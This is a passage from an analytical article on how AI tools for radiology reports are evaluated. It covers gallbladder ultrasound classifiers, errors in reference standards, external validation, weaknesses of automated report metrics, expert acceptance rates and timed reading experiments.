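Even a perfect result on ten patients would be weak evidence, because a tool that detects 80% of cholecystitis cases in the long run would detect all ten about one time in nine.

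A radiologist correcting drafts would probably care more about how many reports contain an error. Out of 100 reports, 93 would have every diagnosis right if seven errors were spread across seven reports, and 99 would if all seven were in the same report. These figures don't include mistakes in the wording, such as placing a lesion on the wrong side.

### Video clips from emergency patients

The closest earlier test of the emergency question comes from the University of Massachusetts. Ge, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Deep Learning Applications using Ultrasound Single View Cines*, trained a model to separate patients who need urgent treatment for an inflamed gallbladder from those who have only stones or nothing wrong. They used short video clips, each showing the gallbladder lengthwise, from adults who came to the emergency department with right-sided upper abdominal pain between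 2017 and 2022. The final clinical diagnosis determined each patient's group:

| Group | Patients | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52 | 104 |
| Gallstones, not urgent | 73 | 88 |
| Acute cholecystitis | 61 | 74 |
| Total | 186 | 266 |

The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the clips to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to the final test. The model was 91% accurate at telling normal clips from abnormal ones, with no false positives, and 82% accurate at telling acute cholecystitis from everything else.

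The model's 82% accuracy is only about ten points above what a program would score by always answering "not urgent", because only 74 of the 266 clips showed cholecystitis. The model was tested on a fifth of the clips, or about 53, so it made roughly ten mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of those were inflamed gallbladders that it called not urgent, a mistake that could delay an operation.

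In the easier comparison, 91% accuracy means about five mistakes. There were no false positives, so all of them must have been abnormal clips that the model called normal. If the test clips had the same mix as the whole collection, about 32 were abnormal, and the model missed roughly one in seven. The perfect specificity is based on about 21 normal clips. A model with a 10% false-positive rate would have about an 11% chance of producing no false positives on 21 normal clips.

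Ge and colleagues also split the collection by clip rather than by patient, and the 52 normal patients had an average of two clips each. If each had exactly two, about seven in ten of the normal test clips would have had a partner from the same patient in the training set. A model can learn to recognize a particular gallbladder or the settings of a particular scan, which makes its measured accuracy too high. This problem affects the normal group most, the same group in which the model had a perfect score.

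#### One positive segment is enough

Ge and colleagues cut each clip into 12-frame segments, and the model classified each segment separately. A clip counted as normal only if the model classified every segment as normal, and as acute cholecystitis if it classified at least one segment as acute cholecystitis.

This makes sense for finding disease, because a thick wall or a rim of fluid may be visible for only a moment as the probe moves. But every additional segment is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the model correctly clears 98% of segments without cholecystitis, and a clip has ten of them, which is four seconds of video at 30 frames a second. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

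1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

If errors were independent, a model that is wrong on 2% of segments would get at least one segment wrong in 18% of ten-segment clips and 33% of twenty-segment clips. Neighboring segments look nearly the same, so their errors tend to occur together, and the true figure for ten-segment clips would be between 2% and 18%.

At a false-alarm rate of 18%, about four of the 21 normal test clips should have triggered an alarm, but none did. Either the model was more than 98% accurate on normal segments, or its errors clustered, or it benefited from training on the same patients. The rule could have caused more errors among the gallstone clips, where a single ambiguous segment is enough to classify a patient with harmless stones as an emergency.

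The same arithmetic applies to a tool that checks for many diagnoses. If it checked for 16 diagnoses, each with 98% specificity and independent errors, about 28% of healthy patients would get at least one false diagnosis.

### Classifiers that score above 98%

Several groups have reported much higher accuracy than Ge and colleagues, mostly with models that classify one still image at a time. In *Detection of Gallbladder Disease Types Using Deep Learning* (2023), Obaid, Turki and colleagues collected 10,692 ultrasound images from hospitals and clinics in Baghdad and sorted them into nine classes, including gallstones, cholecystitis, perforation and cancer. Their best model was 98.35% accurate.

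None of the nine classes was a normal gallbladder, so the model was never tested on whether a patient was ill, which is what most people have the scan to find out. The classes were also nearly equal in size, at about 1,200 images each, so cancer made up about a ninth of the collection. At the average sensitivity of 98.3% and specificity of 99.8% that Obaid and colleagues report, nearly all cancer diagnoses in such a collection would be correct. If only one scan in 1,000 showed cancer, about two in three cancer diagnoses would be wrong.

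It is also unclear whether the training and test sets had patients in common. Obaid and colleagues explain why all of a patient's images should go in the same set, but they don't say that they split the images this way. The 1,782 patients had an average of six images each. If the images were split 80/20 at random, almost every test image would have had another image from the same patient in the training set.

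The published area under the curve (AUC) is inconsistent with the sensitivity and specificity above. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A model with that sensitivity and specificity must have an AUC of at least 0.98, but the published value is 0.934. At least one of the published figures is wrong or comes from a different calculation.

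Bhoyan, Ethila and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Gallbladder Ultrasound Diagnosis*, combined a Baghdad collection with images from a hospital in Chandigarh, India, and added a class for normal gallbladders. They report up to 99.85% accuracy, or six errors in 4,000 test images (400 in each of ten classes). They state that no patient's images were in both the training and test sets.

Part of that score may reflect differences between scanners. Bhoyan and colleagues mention normal gallbladders only when describing the Indian images, which came from a single type of scanner that none of the Baghdad hospitals used. If all the normal images came from India, the model could identify many of them by how that scanner's images look. Testing it on normal gallbladders from Baghdad would show whether it does. Bhoyan and colleagues also warn that accuracy may fall with new scanners, scanning protocols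 and populations, and that the diseases may be more or less common in practice than in their data.

A Taiwanese study by Yu and colleagues, which used a larger and probably messier dataset, had lower scores. It used 17,560 ultrasound images from 2,386 patients, according to *Advancements in Cholelithiasis Diagnosis* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a review of eight studies of AI for gallstones. Some images showed only part of the gallbladder. The model found 92% of the gallstones, and 93% of its detections were correct. The images came from only two types of ultrasound machine, and because they were stills, the model couldn't use movement to tell a small stone from a polyp.

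The same review includes a much smaller Indian study with 60 images, 12 of them for testing, so one mistake changes its accuracy by about eight percentage points.

These models classify a picture or clip that someone has already chosen, while the CU Anschutz tool has to read an examination and write about several organs. Their scores still show that a figure near 100% means little without the details of the test. I would put more weight on Ge and colleagues' 82%, despite its faults, than on 99.85%, because the 82% comes from emergency patients and concerns the decision their doctors faced.

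### Errors in the answer key

All eight studies that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed used a doctor's label on the image as the reference standard. The reviewers rated the risk of bias from this as low in every study. That rating is reasonable for gallstones, which radiologists rarely get wrong on ultrasound, but not for cholecystitis.

A test against radiologists' reports can show that a model is as good as the radiologists, but not that it is better. Suppose 100 patients have cholecystitis and the reports identify 71 of them, in line with the pooled sensitivity of 71% for human readers. A model that learned from such reports and agreed with every one would score 100% on the test while missing 29 patients. A model that also found ten of those 29 would score lower, because the ten would count as false alarms.

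Doctors can miss most cases of gangrenous cholecystitis, in which part of the gallbladder wall dies for lack of blood, before surgery. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 121 patients in whom pathologists confirmed the condition after surgery. Doctors had recognized it before surgery in nine of them. A model that perfectly matched the doctors' diagnoses before surgery would have a sensitivity of 7%.

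A second scan can reveal errors in the radiology reports used as the truth. For *Automated detection of gallbladder stones using a deep learning algorithm*, Meyer, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model on CT scans from a Basel hospital, taking the original radiology report as the truth. They found 178 patients who had also had an ultrasound or MRI within six months. In eight of them, the CT report had missed gallstones that the other scan showed, and in one it had reported stones that the other scan didn't show. About 5% of the labels they could check therefore appeared to be wrong, even though at least two physicians had read every CT. Some of the nine may not have been reading errors, because a stone can form or pass in six months.

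A common alternative is the diagnosis at discharge. Evans, Tozer and colleagues (2021), in *A retrospective evaluation of point of care ultrasound for acute cholecystitis*, used it to judge 332 scans by emergency physicians, each with a matching radiology scan. The discharge diagnosis includes what doctors learned later from blood tests, surgery or the patient's recovery. But doctors also rely on the ultrasound to reach that diagnosis, so a wrong scan result can lead to a wrong diagnosis that appears to confirm it. The final clinical diagnosis used by Ge and colleagues has the same weakness.

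Using pathology as the reference standard avoids this circularity but excludes everyone who keeps their gallbladder. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An integrative deep learning model based on dual-mode ultrasound*, tested a model that distinguishes harmless gallbladder polyps from tumors, and included only patients whose polyps a pathologist had examined after surgery. In the test group of 61, the AUC was 0.80 for separating tumors of any kind from other polyps and 0.84 for separating malignant polyps from benign ones. Polyps in that group averaged 16 mm, and a third were malignant. Between 5% and 10% of people have a gallbladder polyp, but surgeons usually operate only on those of 10 mm or more. The study therefore doesn't show how the model would do on the small polyps that make up most cases.

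The meaning of the CU Anschutz figure, 99.6%, therefore depends on what the reviewers compared the reports with. If they used the images or the hospital's original report, the figure measures agreement with radiologists. To measure how often the tool's cholecystitis diagnoses are correct, someone would have to check them against surgical findings for patients who had surgery and several weeks of follow-up for the rest.

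### Easy scans and hard ones

Researchers who assemble a test from an archive have to decide which scans to include, and the decision can change the score more than the model does. Meyer and colleagues rated how visible the stones were on each of 215 CT scans with gallstones:

| Visibility of the stones | Scans | Scans the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 151 | 149 (98.7%) |
| Moderate | 42 | 40 (95.2%) |
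| Hard | 21 | 8 (38.1%) |

The model's sensitivity over all 215 scans was 92.1%. It was this high because seven in ten scans were easy, and with equal numbers of easy, moderate and hard scans it would be 77%. Radiologists would most want help with the hard scans.

Meyer and colleagues had already removed scans with strong artifacts and any whose report mentioned cholecystitis. Tang, Shi and colleagues excluded 35 of their first 334 patients because the ultrasound images were missing or poor. Such exclusions are normal in early research, which tests whether a method works at all. But emergency patients who can't hold their breath or have a lot of bowel gas still need a report.

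Ge and colleagues' three groups (normal, gallstones, and acute cholecystitis) also leave out some difficult patients. For example, a patient whose gallbladder wall is thick from heart failure, with no stones or infection, fits none of them. A model that can only choose among these groups will get this patient wrong.

The usual remedy is to test on consecutive patients, meaning everyone who had the scan in a given period, and to include poor-quality examinations in the results.

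### Hospitals the model has not seen

A model can also learn features specific to one hospital, such as its scanners' contrast, its sonographers' habits or how its radiologists phrase a normal report. External validation, a test on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data, shows how much the model depends on these features. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* states that an ordinary test set is assumed to resemble the data the model will encounter elsewhere. Testing on scans from the same archive as the training scans leaves that assumption unchecked.

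Models usually do worse on patients from outside their development data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, compared six models' performance on internal and independent data, and all six did at least slightly worse on the independent data. The largest drops were often in specificity. For example, a fracture model trained on younger patients produced many more false positives in older ones.

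Wang and colleagues' CT model for gangrenous cholecystitis had an AUC of 0.965 on its training patients, and 0.879 and 0.887 at two validation centers. Its sensitivity fell from 88% to 77% and 76%. Part of that fall would have occurred even with new patients at the training hospital, because any model does better on the cases it was trained on. Measuring that part would require results for such patients.

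A model can still do well on images from hospitals other than the one where it was developed. In *Ensembled deep learning model outperforms human experts in diagnosing biliary atresia*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a model for biliary atresia, a disease of infants in which the bile ducts are blocked or missing. On gallbladder ultrasound images from six other hospitals, the model had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.7%. The three experts who read the same images had sensitivities between 69.5% and 87.3%, and none matched the model's specificity. All three experts misread 20 images that the model got right, and the reverse happened on another 20. Since their mistakes differed, a doctor and a model together might do better than either alone.

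Many ultrasound studies don't report enough for readers to tell what kind of test they ran. In *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed 32 ultrasound VLMs published up to June 2026, before the CU Anschutz study appeared. They judged the risk of bias to be low for two, high for two and unclear for 28. In 18 of the studies, readers can't tell whether the researchers kept all the images from each patient or examination on one side of the split between training and test data.

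According to the same review, using data from several hospitals doesn't by itself amount to external validation. One of the 32 systems used scans from two centers, but its developers pooled the scans before randomly splitting them into training and test sets, so both sets included scans from both centers.

How to interpret the results from Stanford, Colorado and Johns Hopkins depends on whether each hospital also supplied training data. If all three did, the test shows how the tool does on new patients at hospitals whose data it was trained on. If one did not, its examinations are an external test, and its result is the most informative of the three. A pooled score can hide a poor result there. Suppose that hospital contributed a tenth of the examinations and the tool was 80% accurate on them, against 95% at the other two. The pooled accuracy would be 93.5%, but a fourth hospital that bought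 the tool because of that figure might get accuracy closer to 80%.

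## What experts found when they reviewed AI-written reports

A draft can name the right diagnosis but put the stone in the wrong place or leave out the fluid around the gallbladder, so someone has to check the whole text against the images. Carlson describes two expert checks of the CU Anschutz tool. In the review of 100 reports that produced the 99.6% figure, reviewers also found mistakes in the drafts, which the university describes as easy to catch. In a separate blinded test, experts judged reports without knowing where each came from. They could usually identify the tool's unedited drafts, but they usually couldn't tell a draft edited by a radiologist from an ordinary report.

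Some types of mistakes are easier to catch than others. A reviewer can quickly see from the images that a draft is wrong if it describes a normal gallbladder in a patient who had theirs removed. An omission is harder to notice because there is no sentence to check. Reviewers can list only the mistakes they caught, so their lists will make it look as if all of the tool's mistakes can be caught.

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many mistakes they both missed. Suppose the first finds eight mistakes, the second finds six, and four are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the mistakes the first one found. If she catches half of all mistakes, the total is about 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. The number they missed is probably higher, because a mistake that one radiologist overlooks is often hard for another to see too.

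### What 100 reports can rule out

Dangerous mistakes, such as clearing a patient whose gallbladder is about to perforate, should be rare, and a small sample can easily contain none. If a fraction p of all drafts has a dangerous error, the chance that 100 randomly chosen drafts have none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

| True share of drafts with a dangerous error | Chance of seeing none in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
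| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Statisticians conventionally use the 5% row. If the true rate were above 3%, a sample of this size would have no events less than one time in twenty, so they treat 3% as the upper limit. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n after no events in n cases. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives the same example of 100 people and notes that 1,000 would lower the limit to 0.3%.

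If the reviewers found no dangerous error in the 100 reports, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a hospital that does 5,000 of these scans a year, that would mean 150 drafts a year with a dangerous error. A single dangerous error in the sample would raise the upper limit to nearly 5%. These are error rates for drafts, not rates of harm to patients, because a radiologist reads each draft before signing it.

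The upper limit of 3% also holds only if reviewers recognize every dangerous error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study treatment harms, recommends interpreting a count of zero only after asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harms. If reviewers catch only 80% of dangerous errors, the upper limit rises to about 3.7%.

The miss rate for cholecystitis can be estimated only from patients who have it. With ten such patients and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 26%. This figure comes from the full formula because the rule of three is too rough for so few patients. A hospital that wanted to rule out a miss rate above 3% would need about 100 patients with cholecystitis.

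### Recognizing a machine's draft

In the blinded test, experts usually recognized the unedited drafts, so the drafts differed from ordinary reports in some way. The difference could have been harmless, such as describing every normal liver in the same words, or it could have mattered to the patient, such as leaving out a comparison with last year's scan. Asking the experts how they recognized each draft would show which kind of difference they noticed, which a count of correct guesses doesn't.

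The result for edited drafts shows whether experts could tell the reports apart, not whether the reports were accurate. A report that says "No gallstones" reads the same whether or not the patient has them. A draft can also be correct in every detail and still have a recognizable style.

The edited reports also contain the radiologist's corrections. If the tool missed a stone and the radiologist added it, the experts saw a report with the stone in it. A report could pass whether the radiologist changed one word or rewrote every sentence. The test therefore evaluates the radiologist and the tool together. Separating them would require a record of how many drafts the radiologist signed unchanged, and how many findings she added, removed or corrected in the rest.

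"Most of the time" is also consistent with a difference between edited drafts and ordinary reports. An expert shown pairs containing one of each would pick out the edited draft in about half of them by guessing. An expert who scores 60% may be recognizing something in a fifth of the pairs and guessing at the rest.

The test suggests that a surgeon will probably find an edited report as readable as any other, which is useful because an oddly worded report can cause mistakes even when its findings are right. But the test covered only the finished document, so it doesn't show whether the findings are correct. An expert would have to compare each finding with the images to determine that.

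Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, asked blinded reviewers about content as well. For 200 CT reports on cancer patients, they compared three versions of the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report: the original radiologist's, one by a model adapted to the hospital's reports, and one by a general-purpose model. Ten clinicians rated each version for completeness, correctness, conciseness, clarity, usefulness and possible harm to the patient.

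Radiologists slightly preferred the impressions they had written themselves to the adapted model's, although the difference could have been due to chance. Those who hadn't written the originals showed no preference between the two. Both groups clearly disliked the general-purpose model's version. Several team members work for Rad AI, a company that sells software for writing impressions, so it would be good for others to repeat the comparison.

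Rating each part of a report separately can also show where drafts fall short. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and radiologist-written reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. A board-certified radiologist gave the AI reports a median of 2 for relevant clinical information and the human reports a median of 4. For imaging findings the medians were 2 and 3, and for the description of the scanning technique they were equal. The largest gaps were in clinical information and in the conclusions. A radiologist editing a draft can add the missing clinical information from the patient's record.

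### Why shared words are a poor measure

Expert review is slow, so developers score most drafts with software. The simplest measures count the words that a draft shares with the radiologist's report. One of them, ROUGE-1, can be calculated as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the draft's words that appear in the radiologist's report) and recall (the share of the radiologist's words that appear in the draft).

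Take a radiologist's report that reads "stone in the gallbladder with positive Murphy sign", which has eight words. Three possible drafts would score as follows:

| Draft | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| stone in the gallbladder | 4 of 4 in the draft, 4 of 8 in the reference | 0.67 |
| stone in the gallbladder with negative Murphy sign | 7 of 8 in each | 0.88 |
| stone in the gallbladder with positive Murphy sign | 8 of 8 in each | 1.00 |

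Saved images can't show Murphy's sign. Only the first draft leaves it out, and that draft gets the lowest score. The second draft makes up a result, which is wrong, and still scores higher than the first. If developers select a model by this score, it will tend to guess.

Stock sentences have a similar advantage because most livers look normal, so a draft that always describes a normal liver will share many words with most reports. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* warns that overlap measures can fail to show important omissions or when a model has collapsed into repeating a template. They can also miss improvements. In the CAMEO experiments, ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.45 through the last stage of training, while the score for clinical content rose by almost three points.

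### Counting each kind of mistake

Yang and colleagues scored CAMEO's ultrasound reports against the findings that the saved images support, and counted omissions, wrong statements and unsupported additions separately. An unsupported addition counts against a report even if it is true of the patient.

A language model compares each draft with the list of supported findings and labels the matches and mistakes. Fixed formulas then turn the labels into scores out of 100:

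omission score = 100 × (1 − weight of missed findings ÷ weight of all supported findings)

wrong-statement score = 100 × (1 − total weight of wrong statements ÷ (3 × number of statements in the draft))

The addition score uses the second formula with additions in place of wrong statements. Key findings have a weight of 3, other visible findings 2 and optional findings 1. A partial match counts as half missed. Wrong statements and additions have weights from 1 to 3, depending on their type. In the overall score, omissions count for 40%, wrong statements for 35% and additions for 25%.

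Here is how that would work for an invented gallbladder scan. The images support four findings: a stone (weight 3), a rim of fluid (3), a front wall 5 mm thick (2) and a normal bile duct (1). The draft makes five statements:

| Statement in the draft | Label |
|---|---|
| There is a gallstone | Correct |
| The wall is thick | Partly matches, because the measurement is missing |
| The bile duct is normal | Correct |
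| The stone lies at the far end (it is in the neck) | Wrong, weight 3 |
| The pancreas is normal (no image shows it) | Addition, weight 1 |

The draft omits the fluid, which has a weight of 3, and the measurement, which has a weight of 1. The total weight is 9, so the omission score is 56. The wrong-statement score is 100 × (1 − 3 ÷ 15) = 80, and the addition score is 100 × (1 − 1 ÷ 15) = 93. The overall score is 73.6, close to CAMEO's average of 74.2, even though this draft gets the position of the stone wrong and misses a sign of inflammation.

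The overall score has another weakness. A blank report makes no wrong statements and no additions, so it gets full marks for both:

| | Omissions | Wrong statements | Additions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | 56.4 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 74.2 |
| EchoVLM | 29.3 | 77.4 | 64.9 | 55.0 |
| A blank report | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60.0 |

A blank page would get a better total score than EchoVLM. Yang and colleagues publish all three parts of the score and describe the total as an auxiliary measure, but anyone who compares systems by the total alone could choose the one that leaves out more. A report's length also affects its score. The formula divides the weight of wrong statements by the number of statements, so adding five correct sentences to the draft above would raise its wrong-statement score from 80 to 90, even though the stone would still be in the wrong place.

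CAMEO's omission score, the weakest of its three, ranged from 66.1 for liver scans to 44.4 for thyroid scans. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* found a similar weakness in AI reports on X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Two blinded readers judged 76% of the AI reports usable, compared with 88% of those by the doctors who performed the procedure. They noted invented findings in 17% of the AI reports and 14% of the doctors' reports, a difference that could be chance. Almost all the unacceptable AI reports had missed a severe narrowing near the start of a major artery.

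This suggests that checking a draft sentence by sentence isn't enough when cholecystitis is suspected. If the draft leaves out the rim of fluid, a radiologist could confirm every sentence and still miss it unless she also reads the scan herself.

### One radiologist's ratings of CAMEO

A language model did the labeling, so Yang and colleagues also asked a radiologist to rate the reports. For each of 30 cases she or he saw the images and four reports in random order, with no sign of which system had written which, and gave each report a score from 1 to 5:

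| System | Average rating | CAMEO rated higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | 3.57 | |
| The same base model trained on the original reports | 2.73 | 22 / 3 / 5 |
| Lingshu-32B, a general medical model | 1.90 | 23 / 7 / 0 |
| EchoVLM | 1.73 | 23 / 5 / 2 |

CAMEO's lead over EchoVLM is too large to be explained by which 30 cases the researchers picked. But it may overstate how much better CAMEO is as an ultrasound model, because CAMEO's training reports came from the same public collection as the main benchmark. The fairer comparison is with the version trained on the collection's original, unfiltered reports. CAMEO leads that version by 0.84 points, about half its lead over EchoVLM.

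The ratings also varied widely around their average of 3.57. The standard deviation was 1.41, which is large on a scale that spans only four points, so some reports must have been good and others poor. With 30 cases, the average is uncertain by about half a point either way. That range accounts for the choice of cases but not for how a second radiologist would have rated them.

The ratings partly support the automated score. CAMEO's reports with higher scores tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that both put the reports in the same order. This is good enough to compare versions of a model during development, but not to decide which individual drafts are safe to sign.

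### Chest X-ray reports that radiologists would sign

Researchers have done much larger expert reviews for chest X-rays. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, trained a model on 8.8 million X-rays and their reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists then judged reports on 2,145 other X-rays, accepting a report only if they would endorse it as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's drafts, 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of reports by GPT-4V, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

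Radiologists would have changed more than a quarter of their colleagues' reports, so a realistic target for a draft's acceptance rate is closer to 73% than to 100%. The reviewers ranked the specialized model's draft first of the three in 60% of ratings. This is compatible with its slightly lower acceptance rate, because even the top-ranked report can need a correction.

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review of 101 studies, give error counts for this evaluation, but one of them is wrong. The text puts false positives in the AI drafts at 1,527 of 8,580 ratings, or 11.3%. In fact 1,527 is 17.8% of 8,580, and it is also the review's figure for findings that radiologists' reports missed. A table in the same review has 971, which fits the percentage. The original abstract has a slip of its own,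 with 8,680 ratings in one place, but four radiologists and 2,145 X-rays make 8,580. The consistent figures are:

| Share of 8,580 ratings | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 6,047 (70.5%) | 6,288 (73.3%) |
| False-positive finding | 971 (11.3%) | 831 (9.7%) |
| Missed finding | 1,584 (18.5%) | 1,527 (17.8%) |

The AI drafts had 2,555 errors across the two kinds and 2,533 rejections, while the radiologists' reports had 2,358 errors and 2,292 rejections. The close match suggests that reviewers mostly rejected reports for errors rather than style, although only the individual ratings could confirm this. The 8,580 ratings include four for each X-ray, so the small differences between the columns are less certain than the large totals suggest.

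A single AI-written draft can be both better and worse than a radiologist's report. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a draft that included a broken collarbone missing from the radiologist's report. The same draft also reported a collapsed lung that none of the three radiologists who set the reference standard had seen, and referred to a CT scan the model had never received.

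#### Where reviewers draw the line

Acceptance rates depend heavily on the definition of "acceptable." According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had seven chest radiologists judge reports by two standards. The radiologists accepted 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of human ones when minor edits were allowed, but 66.8% and 75.7% when no edits were allowed. Depending on the standard, an announcement could truthfully describe the same AI reports as about equal to radiologists' reports or as clearly worse.

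The stricter standard is a closer measure of whether a draft saves work. In remarks published by RSNA, a professional society for radiologists, Hong argued that acceptability is key to whether drafts improve efficiency, because reviewing and revising them can also be a burden. Timed experiments can measure how long the edits take.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, tested whether well-written reports are also accurate. Three chest radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients by five models and by the hospital's own radiologists. They counted as a serious miss any error that was clinically significant and that a radiologist should not have made:

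| Source | Median length in words | Clearly written | Serious miss | Acceptable with at most minor edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 78.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 10 | 82.9% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 78.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 88.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 88.4% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 69.7% | 16.8% | 71.4% |

Lingshu's reports were among the clearest and by far the least accurate. It missed the collapsed lung in all nine patients who had one. MedGemma's reports were the hardest to read, but it made fewer serious misses than any other model except AIRead. This is the best evidence here that testing a report's style can't replace testing its accuracy.

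AIRead did better than the radiologists, but several details complicate this result. Residents wrote most of the human reports, and a doctors' strike increased the workload of the specialists who wrote the rest. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen the patient's CT scan before finalizing the X-ray report, which would have helped them. Compared with CT, AIRead detected more of the cloudy areas that can indicate pneumonia (77.8% versus 60.7% for the radiologists), but it correctly cleared fewer patients without them (70.6% versus 85.1%).

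One member of Lim's team works for Soombit.ai, the Korean company that makes AIRead. Soombit.ai also made the model in Hwang's study, and Lim's team cites Hong's study as its source on AIRead. So the three favorable evaluations probably tested versions of one product, and they provide little evidence about what an average model can do.

The table also shows how hard it is to blind reviewers. They can easily tell a 275-word report from a five-word one, and a reviewer who dislikes long reports will mark MedGemma's down without knowing which model wrote them. One of the three radiologists did consistently give MedGemma's reports lower marks for clarity. Reviewers of ultrasound drafts would face the same problem if the tool's drafts differed in length from the hospital radiologists' reports.

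Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies, only six of which concerned ultrasound. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and rated the certainty of the evidence on both acceptance and errors as very low. The most common problem in the technical studies was failing to account properly for drafts that were unusable or that the software never produced, which put 66 of 68 at high risk of bias. In a hospital, a radiologist would have to write each of those reports from scratch.

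## Experiments comparing radiologists with and without AI drafts

The university says the CU Anschutz tool saves radiologists time, but Carlson gives no reading times. To measure a saving, researchers have to time the same radiologists, or comparable ones, on the same examinations with and without drafts.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing radiologists with and without AI drafts for abdominal ultrasound. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that compared AI with human readers. Only one used ultrasound, and it was about kidney masses. The closest match, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, reports that readers' median time per case fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds with AI, although two readers were no faster. Those times cover judging each case, not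 writing a report. The best evidence on drafts therefore comes from other types of imaging, mostly chest X-rays.

### RaDialog, one radiologist at a time

In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that works like autocomplete on a phone. Its model, RaDialog, first lists suspected findings, and the radiologist corrects the list. As the radiologist types, the tool shows the next few words in gray, and pressing Tab accepts them. It shows suggested words only while the model gives them a probability above 50%.

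Three radiologists each reported the same 50 chest X-rays twice, once with the tool and once without. They typed the unaided reports in full, without templates.

| Radiologist | Without AI | With AI | Time saved (95% confidence interval) | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 s | 52 s | 27% (17% to 37%) | 68% |
| Second | 143 s | 127 s | 11% (−1% to 23%) | 66% |
| Third | 134 s | 147 s | −9% (−30% to 11%) | 41% |
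| All | 114 s | 105 s | 7.8% (−0.7% to 16.3%) | 59% |

Only the first radiologist's time saving is statistically significant. The third was slower with the tool, but that could easily be due to chance, and so could the overall time saving (p = 0.08). The three radiologists differ so much that their average is a poor guide to how much time a fourth would save.

The overall figures also don't match three full sets of 50 reports, but they match exactly if the analysis used 50 reports from the first radiologist, 47 from the second and 40 from the third. The slowest result would then count for less than the others. Weighting the three radiologists equally would give a saving of about 6.6%.

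The experiment timed radiologists from their first keystroke to their last. Before typing, a radiologist looks at the X-ray and, with the tool, also goes through the list of suspected findings. The times in the table probably leave out most of this work, so the experiment measured typing more than reading.

Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool helped most with complex reports. They split the reports by how long each had taken without AI. The long ones were 18.3% faster with the tool, and the short ones were 12.7% slower, though the slowdown wasn't significant. I don't think this shows much about complexity. A report can take long because the case is hard, or because the radiologist was tired or got interrupted. In the latter case, the second attempt will usually be quicker with or without AI. Likewise, reports that happened to go fast the first time will usually be slower the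 second time. Even a useless tool would therefore produce a weaker version of the same pattern. When the researchers grouped the X-rays by their findings instead, the largest time saving (about 23%) was for X-rays with a single finding, which aren't the most complex.

Software compared the reports with the hospital's originals and found no significant change in diagnostic content. The F1 score for findings was 0.37 with the tool and 0.40 without it. No outside radiologist checked the reports.

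All three radiologists felt that the tool saved them time, including the third, who was slower with it on average but gave it 4 out of 5 for speed. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that rely on radiologists' own estimates. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), for example, the average self-reported time to interpret a CT scan and write the report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with AI, but the paper describes its results as preliminary perceptions.

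### Junior radiologists in three Chinese hospitals

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, ran a larger experiment on new patients. (The first author is Yaowei Bai of Wuhan, not the Colorado radiologist.) Their model, Janus-Pro-CXR, drafts a full chest X-ray report in a second or two on a laptop. The researchers randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists, with one to three years' experience, to work with or without its drafts. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the patient got a result.

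Five experienced radiologists rated the juniors' reports from 1 to 5. The average was 4.36 with AI and 4.12 without. Reports took 120.6 seconds with AI and 147.6 without, a saving of 18.3%. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports a similar saving, 15.5%, from routine hospital use of another model. Timing started when the radiologist began looking at the X-ray, so it measures the whole job better than RaDialog's timing does.

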